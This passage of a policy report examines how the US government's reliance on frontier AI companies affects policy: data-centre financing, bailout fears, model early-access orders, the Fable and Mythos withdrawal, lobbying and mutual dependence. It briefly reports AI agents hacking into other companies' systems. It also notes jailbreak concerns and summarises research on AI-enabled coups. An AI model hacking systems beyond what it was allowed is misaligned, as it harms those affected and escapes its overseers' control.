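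Federal help also cannot replace state approval. Texas stopped issuing permits for data-centre gas plants for two months in autumn 2026, then in November approved 620 gas engines, with a combined capacity of almost 2.6 GW, for the Shackelford County site. The previous permit had covered less than half of what the site needs, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until new safeguards were in place.

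### The Ohio campus on federal land

The federal government is most directly involved in Pike County, Ohio, where it enriched uranium during the Cold War. The Energy Department is leasing part of the old plant to an affiliate of SB Energy, a SoftBank company, which is also using private land nearby. In return, SB Energy will pay to speed up the site's clean-up, according to the Department of Energy (2026). It will also pay for $4.2 billion of new power lines. The department did not state the rent in either of its March 2026 announcements.

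SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would lease about 8 GW of computing capacity there for 20 years, with the first 800 MW expected in 2028 and construction continuing until 2032. OpenAI will pay only once capacity is ready.

Public money from Japan reaches the project. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) puts Japanese funding for 9.2 GW of gas power at $33.3 billion. The money is part of the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest in the United States under its 2025 trade deal, and the US President chooses which projects it funds. The US government thus directed another country's money to a power plant that OpenAI's largest data centre needs, without lending American taxpayers' money to OpenAI.

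Nvidia is taking much of the financial risk. It will be the campus's only chip supplier, and it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, SB Energy could sell the site and Nvidia would make up the loss in value. The guarantee supports the first 4.25 GW. Nvidia also has an option on the other 3.75 GW, according to SB Energy (2026).

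The Energy Department says that the campus "could" support research in fusion, quantum computing and national security, but that statement does not give it a right to use the campus, and OpenAI is the announced customer for the full 8 GW. The department would still be worse off if the project failed, because SB Energy's payments fund clean-up that the government would otherwise have to carry out itself, or allow that work to happen sooner.

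The department is trying similar arrangements elsewhere. In July 2026 the power company NextEra and the investment firm Brookfield announced early plans for another former enrichment plant, in Paducah, Kentucky.

### The argument over a federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a conference that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", as quoted by The Edge Singapore. A backstop is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower can't. The government pays nothing at first, and the borrower gets a lower interest rate because taxpayers take on risk that lenders would otherwise bear. If a guarantee cut the rate by three percentage points on borrowing of $31.2 billion, the estimated cost of Abilene, the borrower would save about $936 million a year in interest.

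Friar withdrew the remark that day. She wrote on LinkedIn that her use of the word "backstop" "muddies the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments (Dataconomy, 2025). Her clarification still described a role for the state. Wheeler (2025), in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, quoted her as saying that industrial capacity "requires the private sector and government playing their part".

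The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier AI companies and that if one failed, "others will take its place". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "we do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", Tom's Hardware reported. He added that the company had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. On 7 November, officials said that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

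OpenAI had, however, asked for other help. In a letter to the White House science office on 27 October, the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025) reported the request two days after Friar's remark. The credit refunds 35% of what a company invests in factories that make chips or chip-making equipment, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

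If all of Abilene's estimated cost had qualified, the credit would have been worth about $10.9 billion. Much of that would have gone to Oracle, which owns the chips, though OpenAI might have benefited through lower prices. Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees for OpenAI's data centres, but it left out a request for a potentially very large subsidy. Unlike a guarantee, a tax credit costs the government money even if the borrower never defaults.

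The administration has held to its refusal to give direct guarantees, and there is no sign that Congress has extended the credit to data centres. But the government does help finance the power that data centres use. Less than two weeks after the dispute, the Energy Department lent Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the reactor's output. In his July 2025 order on permits, President Trump had also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to provide financial support for data-centre projects, possibly through loans, loan guarantees or tax incentives. By "not on the table", the administration thus seems to have ruled out rescuing AI companies, but not all public finance for their infrastructure.

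In Ohio, the guarantee that Friar had described came from Nvidia instead. This supports the administration's view that private companies could finance the construction. Nvidia had a strong reason to help, since it expects to sell the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that the arrangement was circular, saying that "OpenAI will pay the lease". But if OpenAI didn't pay, Nvidia would have to, just as it was losing one of its largest customers.

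### The Genesis Mission and the national laboratories

The government has kept more control at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, directing the department to link its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories in one platform, then use it to train AI models and run experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 research challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one of them.

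The following month 24 organisations signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. With so many companies involved, the department should find it easier to replace any one of them. The order also called for clear rules on who would own and license the results. Without such rules, a company could help train a model on government data and then charge the government to use it.

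The Department of Energy owns some of the machines, and companies provide others. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The chip company AMD and its partners agreed to supply equipment and capital for two newer machines at Oak Ridge, Lux and Discovery. A department official told Reuters in October 2025 that the department would host these machines and share their computing power with the companies.

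| Project | Who owns or provides the machines | Who uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene | Oracle owns the chips | OpenAI |
| Ohio campus | SB Energy owns the data centre, which will hold only Nvidia chips | OpenAI |
| Venado, Los Alamos | The Energy Department | Researchers at the weapons laboratories |
| Lux and Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD and its partners provide them, and the department hosts them | The department and the companies |

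If OpenAI withdrew its model from Venado, the laboratories would still have the computer and could install another model after the usual testing. Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories, had given about 10,000 staff access to Claude in 2025. Its parent agency paused work that used Claude after the President's ban in February 2026, but the laboratory still had its own supercomputers. A similar withdrawal in Ohio would leave the government with only the land.

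### The same model abroad

OpenAI began offering foreign governments a version of this arrangement in May 2025 through its OpenAI for Countries programme. The company helps countries build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, in coordination with the US government. It also asked partner countries to invest in Stargate in the United States.

The UAE was the first partner country. Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW site in Abu Dhabi that G42 will build and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The first 200 MW was due in 2026. The project needed American export licences for its chips, so the US government has more power over it than over a domestic site. Abu Dhabi also has influence, because its investment fund MGX was one of Stargate's original funders.

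The British government has made looser agreements. It signed a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025 on using AI in public services, and one with OpenAI that July on possible uses in areas such as justice, defence and education. The OpenAI memorandum also covered infrastructure investment and sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding or commits the government to buy anything. Like the nominal-price offers in the United States, they give the companies early access to officials who are deciding what to buy. But Britain can end these agreements more easily than a country that has built a data centre around one company can end its own.

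### How a company could become too large to fail

A company's lenders, contractors and landlords can press the government to rescue it even if no agency uses its products.

In a hypothetical case, lenders put $50 billion into data centres for one AI company, which then stops paying. Another tenant will take the buildings, but at a rent that makes them worth only $30 billion, so the lenders lose $20 billion. Officials expect those losses to cost pension funds, suppliers and local employers another $25 billion, so a $15 billion rescue looks cheap. They would have done better to rule out a rescue before anyone lent the money, because lenders who expect one take bigger risks. But lenders know that officials may change their minds, so the promise may not deter them.

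OpenAI's obligations are large enough to make this a reasonable worry. It had signed computing contracts worth about $730 billion by November 2026, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). That is roughly 20 times its expected 2026 revenue of $36 billion. The total comes from a small tracking site and includes maximum amounts that OpenAI may never have to spend. Most of the contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it is unclear how much OpenAI must pay.

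OpenAI's partners carry most of the debt. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had no debt in June and had spent only $46 million on capital equipment in a quarter. In July the company projected that by 2030 it would use about $856 billion of computing and infrastructure but burn only $278 billion in cash. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) attributes the gap partly to others financing much of the construction. The projection also assumes that annual revenue will grow nearly tenfold, to $350 billion.

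In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Bonds linked to data centres then fell, according to Bisnow. Friar had told colleagues that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts without faster growth, Quartz (2026) reported.

In late November 2026, the Bank of England warned in its Financial Stability Report that AI financing across the wider market was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank did not argue for rescues, but the opacity it described could lead to one, because officials who can't see who holds the losses may be reluctant to let a large borrower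 fail.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has argued that this may be OpenAI's aim. In a letter to the company, she was concerned that it was "laying the groundwork for government guarantees". In another letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee, she suggested that it was pursuing "a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy. The request for tax credits shows that OpenAI wanted public support, but not that it took on obligations to force a rescue, since it could also become entangled by growing fast with borrowed money.

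The main counterargument is Sacks's point about substitutes. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, similarly argued that technology has no equivalent of a too-big-to-fail bank, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. If OpenAI closed, most people could use Claude or Gemini instead. Other companies could also lease its data centres, as Microsoft did with the capacity that OpenAI gave up in Abilene.

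This is a good argument against rescuing OpenAI itself, because the government could let its shareholders lose everything while other companies took over the buildings. The argument is weaker if the whole industry is in trouble. Microsoft took the Abilene capacity when every large AI company wanted more computing. If demand fell generally, the other four companies on Sacks's list would give up leases too. The government might then protect lenders, or companies such as Oracle, which by AIStockWire's count has roughly $300 billion of AI contracts, all from OpenAI. The government has shown some willingness to support technology companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel.

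By early December 2026, no AI developer had received a federal bailout. This is weak evidence of what the government would do in a crisis, because none of the largest developers had failed.

Public opposition to data centres has made a rescue harder to defend. In a Gallup poll from May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*). Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Democrats won both houses of Congress after campaigning for limits on construction.

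OpenAI responded two days later with concessions to the public. It pledged not to use non-disclosure agreements with local officials and to protect other electricity customers from the cost of cancelled projects. It also repeated an earlier commitment to pay for its own power and grid upgrades, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026).

The votes also limit future pressure for a rescue, because a data centre that is never built leaves no debt, but they do less about projects already under way. A town that has approved a data centre may come to rely on its taxes and jobs, and its representatives could want to keep the tenant in business even if they would have voted against the project at the start. A large rescue would probably need money from Congress, where members from such places would be outnumbered by those whose voters never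 wanted a data centre. The administration could use existing loan programmes without Congress, but these mainly finance energy projects, so it could more easily rescue the power plants than the companies that buy the power.

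## Whether supplier status has changed policy

A possible rescue is one way a company could use its government ties to influence policy. It could also threaten to withdraw its product, limit what its models will do, supply expertise that officials lack, or exchange staff with the agencies it deals with.

### Routes to influence

A supplier's threat to withdraw works if the government would lose more from the withdrawal than from giving way. The supplier may not need to make the threat, because officials who know that a replacement would take six months may drop a proposal before the company hears of it. That would leave little evidence. In the one public test, the Pentagon chose to spend months replacing Anthropic rather than accept its two restrictions.

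A company can limit how officials use its model without negotiating with the government. If it trains the model to refuse certain requests, the refusals apply to every official who uses it. A contract can require "any lawful use", but someone still has to retrain the model or change its settings to remove the refusals.

Officials also rely on companies to tell them what AI can do. Developers have usually run more tests on their models than anyone else, and even an honest company can shape a decision by choosing which risks to measure. Staff who move between companies and agencies bring their views and contacts with them. The government could also gain an interest in a company's survival because of the company's debts and the jobs it supports, as with Stargate.

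Of the ways a company can influence policy, only the threat to stop supplying the government depends entirely on the government being a customer. Meta, which gives its models away and has little federal AI revenue, could use most of the others. If Meta and OpenAI get the same policy decisions, federal contracts probably don't explain them.

### Theories of business power

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in democracies. Politicians need jobs and growth to win elections, but private owners decide whether to invest. If a government adopts a policy that owners dislike, they invest less and voters blame the government. This gives owners influence over policy even when they don't lobby. By this reasoning, an administration that counts on data-centre construction for growth would hesitate to regulate AI even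 if the government bought nothing from AI companies.

Business still loses many political fights, and Lindblom's theory doesn't easily explain which ones. Pepper Culpepper offered an answer in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), which compared the rules on corporate takeovers in several rich democracies. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while voters paid little attention, because politicians and journalists deferred to the managers' expertise. That expertise counted for less once the public began to care. GSA's decision to soften its AI contract clause after industry comments fits Culpepper's theory, since few voters follow procurement rules.

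In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) described a more extreme form of power, which would come from future AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. They expected rising costs to leave only a few companies able to develop such AI, and AI that speeds up AI research could put one of them far ahead. Developers already use models internally for months before release, and would probably keep the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer. A few executives or officials could then have abilities that nobody else had.

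If one developer led by a wide margin, outsiders might lack the expertise to audit its systems, and the government and military would depend on a single provider. Davidson and colleagues therefore advised governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies. Spending more on switching would not help if no other company offered a comparable system.

Anthropic came closest to changing policy through its status as a supplier in spring 2026, when it chose who could use the unusual hacking abilities of its Mythos model. The White House and the NSA took an interest in Mythos despite the Pentagon's designation, which suggests that having something the government wanted helped Anthropic. That help didn't last, and in June the administration forced the company to withdraw Mythos.

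### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, after inviting comments from companies and the public. The table compares the plan with what four companies requested that March.

| Company | Federal AI role when it commented | Requests largely met | Requests missed or only partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT for agencies, a model for the nuclear weapons laboratories | Faster construction, more federal use of AI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, relief from state laws |
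| Anthropic | Claude on classified networks through Palantir | More electricity, government testing of models for security risks | Tighter controls on chip exports to China |
| Google | Cloud services and office software | More electricity, more federal use of AI | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, a federal override of state laws |
| Meta | Free Llama models | Support for open models | Freedom to train on copyrighted work |

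The plan did not settle the copyright question, although President Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learn from. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds, which was much weaker than overriding state AI laws.

Companies with larger government roles did not consistently get more of the policies they wanted. Anthropic had the only frontier model on the military's classified networks and opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China, yet the administration cleared the way for Nvidia to resume those sales days before the plan came out. Meta got the strong support for open models that it had asked for, though it sold little to the government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with no model of its own to sell, had also asked for that support.

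The timing is also evidence against supplier influence, because the plan appeared before the nominal-price offers of August 2025, at a time when few agencies had much AI to lose. President Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025 as part of a policy of removing barriers to AI. In September 2025, the White House science office began reviewing federal rules that might hinder AI under the same policy, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Companies may have influenced particular passages, but much of the plan matched what the administration already wanted.

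### Attempts to override state AI laws

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted federal rules to replace at least some state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill.

The administration then acted without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws to challenge and linked the review to federal grants. The next month the Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge such laws. The department also joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

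In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state regulation of AI development. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models (Reason, 2026). A bipartisan House draft in June would have temporarily overridden some state laws. By early December Congress had not passed an override, and California and New York had adopted their own rules for frontier models.

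Most of the large developers therefore got help from the President but failed in Congress. The government's dependence on its suppliers does not explain either result well. Anthropic was as deeply involved in government as any of them, yet it opposed the proposed 2025 ban on state AI laws. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz supported a federal override of those laws without having large government AI contracts.

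xAI's lawsuit is a more plausible case of special treatment, because Elon Musk had worked for the President while owning the company. But the Justice Department had created a task force to bring this kind of challenge, so it might have joined a similar lawsuit by any company. Culpepper's theory fits the Senate vote well. Governors, parents' groups and artists had all campaigned against the ban, and by the end almost no senator would defend it.

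### The fight over early access to models

In May 2026 the White House prepared to ask developers, through an executive order, to let the government examine powerful models before release. Mythos had shown how useful such models could be to hackers. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing after calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the investor David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March.

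| Company | Federal AI role in May 2026 | Position on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agreement for classified networks, ChatGPT in civilian agencies | In favour |
| Anthropic | Barred from Pentagon contracts, Claude in civilian agencies | In favour |
| xAI | Agreement for classified networks through SpaceX, Grok in civilian agencies | Musk lobbied against it |
| Meta | Free Llama models | Zuckerberg lobbied against it |

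Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had signaled support for voluntary vetting. They lost that dispute to a group that included Meta, the company with the smallest government role. According to Semafor, Musk and others succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the Vice President's office who wanted faster AI development. Nobody is reported to have used a government contract as leverage.

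The callers may also have had less influence than they appeared to. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason for the delay was that President Trump "just hates regulation".

The President signed a milder version twelve days later, on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the final order set 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Both sides could therefore say they had got some of what they wanted.

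Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and the government choose those partners together.

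Participation is voluntary, and the President added that nothing in this part of the order authorised a mandatory licence. He probably could not have imposed one by order. *Just Security*, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no basis in statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

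### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under existing export-control law. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, the company's most powerful public model, or Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available to selected users. The ban applied inside the United States too, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for everyone.

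Officials feared that someone could bypass Fable's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

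According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the directive followed a report about a jailbreak, which Amazon had given to the administration. If so, one supplier's expertise helped trigger action against another. This does not look like a commercial victory for Amazon, which is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. The government had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with Anthropic before the launch, so its readiness to act on an outside report suggests that it had limited confidence in its own assessment.

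In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It then lifted the remaining controls, and Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to give federal testers its frontier models before release and to dedicate research teams to the government's priorities.

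Bove thought Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts, but its Pentagon agreement had been small relative to its revenue. Its plan to go public probably gave it a stronger reason to cooperate, because investors would worry about a company whose main product the government could suddenly shut off.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

While the Anthropic controls were still in place, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

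OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released the model to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

OpenAI had a new agreement for classified work, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Being a favoured supplier did not exempt OpenAI from intervention, but it was treated more gently. It received a request before launch and a delay of about 12 days, while Anthropic received an order that removed models people were already using. Good relations may explain the difference, but Anthropic had also reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic when it received its own request.

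Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards the outcome as licensing in practice. He argues this more fully in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, writing that the government had decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. He adds that a developer could refuse to take part but would risk export controls. His October 2026 article on the legal site *Lawfare*, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, noted that the administration still had not released its framework for early access.

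Analysts with different politics agreed that the US now had a de facto approval system for AI models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the system under the June order as "de facto involuntary." In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) thought the GPT-5.6 request settled whether Anthropic had been singled out.

The licensing label fits the events of June and July, though the system lacked much of what a licensing law would usually provide, such as criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Anthropic action "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Conner accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

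These decisions are strong evidence that the government could still restrain its suppliers despite depending on them. In two weeks it restricted the newest models of two of its most important AI developers, over the objections of one and with the reluctant consent of the other. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that many in the industry had counted on President Trump's hands-off approach and that some now missed Biden-style regulation. The restrictions were brief, though, and officials might have kept them longer if they had needed the companies less.

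### The accord of 29 September

By September the pressure for regulation had grown. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The companies also agreed to work to stop their AI from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary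 safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

President Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that broke it would face criticism but no legal penalty. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

Anthropic wanted more than self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". OpenAI had also proposed stronger measures in a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate". Such a gate would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government, and could favour established suppliers over small rivals. The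 accord included audits, but nobody has reported that it included a procurement gate.

All six companies accepted the same terms, even though Anthropic was barred from Pentagon contracts, Meta mostly gave its models away and Nvidia mainly sold chips. Supplier status therefore explains little about the accord. The administration had opposed regulation from the start, and with midterm elections five weeks away, it also needed to show voters that it was acting on AI safety.

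### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the bipartisan June draft, combined limits on state laws with transparency rules, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Later proposals went further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December, described three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

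- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm caused by their models.

Several large developers had sought since 2025 to have stronger state laws overridden, but none of the three proposals would do this. The proposals do include evaluations like those in OpenAI's blueprint and a legal power to block releases, which Anthropic had endorsed in June. This is weak evidence that the companies' contracts influenced policy, because lawmakers were also responding to the hacking incidents and to an unregulated form of licensing that Conner and others had criticised. The liability rule would cost Anthropic and OpenAI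 as well as their rivals. If Congress removed that rule but kept those that favour established developers, the evidence of industry influence would be stronger.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Lobbying and political donations are the main alternative explanation for the companies' policy successes. In federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported roughly $3 million each. These totals cover all lobbying subjects, and much of Meta's spending was unrelated to AI.

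Campaign contributions were larger and often came from individuals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, The Straits Times reported. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards.

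Money explains some decisions better than contracts do. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz supplied little that they could withdraw from the government, but they spent heavily on politics and got an executive order against state AI laws and support for open models. Technology executives' wealth and large donations may also help explain why the President takes their calls.

Donations do not fully explain policy, however. Brockman's donation did not save the May draft that OpenAI supported, and OpenAI still had to hold back GPT-5.6 the following month. The industry's campaign to override state laws had failed in Congress by December. Donors may also give to politicians who already agree with them, and the administration had promised to deregulate AI before the Brockmans made their gift.

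Companies can also help officials in ways that don't appear in lobbying or donation totals. On the day of the accord, the administration launched an AI tool for finding government services, and the event's programme listed Google, SpaceX and Meta among the sponsors.

### Moves between companies and government

In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise on modernising the Army. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. OpenAI got its Pentagon agreement the same month.

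The timing is weak evidence that the commission won OpenAI the agreement, although it looked bad. Anthropic, Google and xAI got similar agreements that summer without having anyone in the group. Meta had an executive in the group but was not among the eight companies the Pentagon chose for its classified networks in May 2026. The officers could still have influenced what the Army thinks it needs, which would be harder to detect than a contract.

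Several ethics rules apply to people who move between the two sides:

- **While in government:** The criminal conflict-of-interest law that applied to Musk also covers reserve officers on duty. It counts an outside employer's finances as the official's own, so an OpenAI executive generally couldn't help decide an OpenAI contract. The government can grant waivers.
- **On joining from a company:** For a year, officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving their former employer, such as its contracts, unless their agency authorises them to take part.
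- **On leaving for a company:** Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract they worked on substantially. Senior officials also face a cooling-off period before they can lobby their old agency for someone else. Some officials who handled contracts worth more than $10 million can't take pay from the contractor for a year.

These rules address contracts much better than broad policy. The conflict-of-interest law covers decisions about particular companies or a narrow industry, but usually not advice on a policy that affects many different groups. An executive could recuse himself from every purchase of his company's product and still help persuade the Army to use more AI. Former officials can also generally advise companies behind the scenes.

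Sacks shows how informal a former official's influence can be. About two months after leaving his White House post, he called the President to oppose the May order. Cooling-off rules mainly restrict lobbying for someone else, so they would not normally stop a former adviser from giving his own opinion. Sacks is an AI investor, but he had no frontier AI company of his own to protect, and he may simply have thought the order was bad policy.

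Appointing former government officials to their boards has not reliably protected companies either. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board in 2024. Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in President Trump's first term, to its board in February 2026. Two weeks later the President told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

### Mutual dependence

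The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one party's power over another comes from the other's dependence on it. If two parties depend on each other, each has some power and neither can simply give orders. Mutual dependence describes the relationship between the government and the frontier AI companies better than one-sided influence does.

The government and the companies depend on each other. In NSPM-11, issued three days after the June order on early access, President Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. That would be difficult if officials drove the developers away. The companies need permits, chips and export licences, and since June they have in effect also needed the government's consent to release their strongest models.

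The government can hurt a supplier faster than the supplier can hurt the government. The Commerce Department shut off Anthropic's best models in one evening, while Anthropic had no power to disable the copies of Claude already running on military systems. Much of the government's power comes from its legal authority, which it would have even if it bought nothing. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials shape the industry by intervening in particular companies without clear rules. Companies therefore have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the White House, whether or not it is a customer.

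Mutual dependence can also give the government and its suppliers an advantage over everyone else. After the June standoff, Anthropic proposed working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them, which it hoped would become the basis of industry-wide rules. If officials adopt the scale, four large government suppliers will have helped write a standard for their competitors, though they may also be the best qualified to write it.

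It is hard to check whether supplier status has changed policy because the early-access framework is secret. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, according to people familiar with the process. This could spare smaller developers a review, but companies that work with such models were unsure whether they could submit them. The large developers that negotiated with the government may understand the rules much better than their rivals.

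The framework also affects who can use a powerful model first. Mythos went to more than 100 companies and agencies before Fable returned to the public, and GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies. Conner pointed out that, under unpublished rules, an administration could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened. Such favoritism would be a small, early version of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warned about, and it would require a company and the government to cooperate. Buying from several suppliers would not prevent it if they all followed the same secret list.
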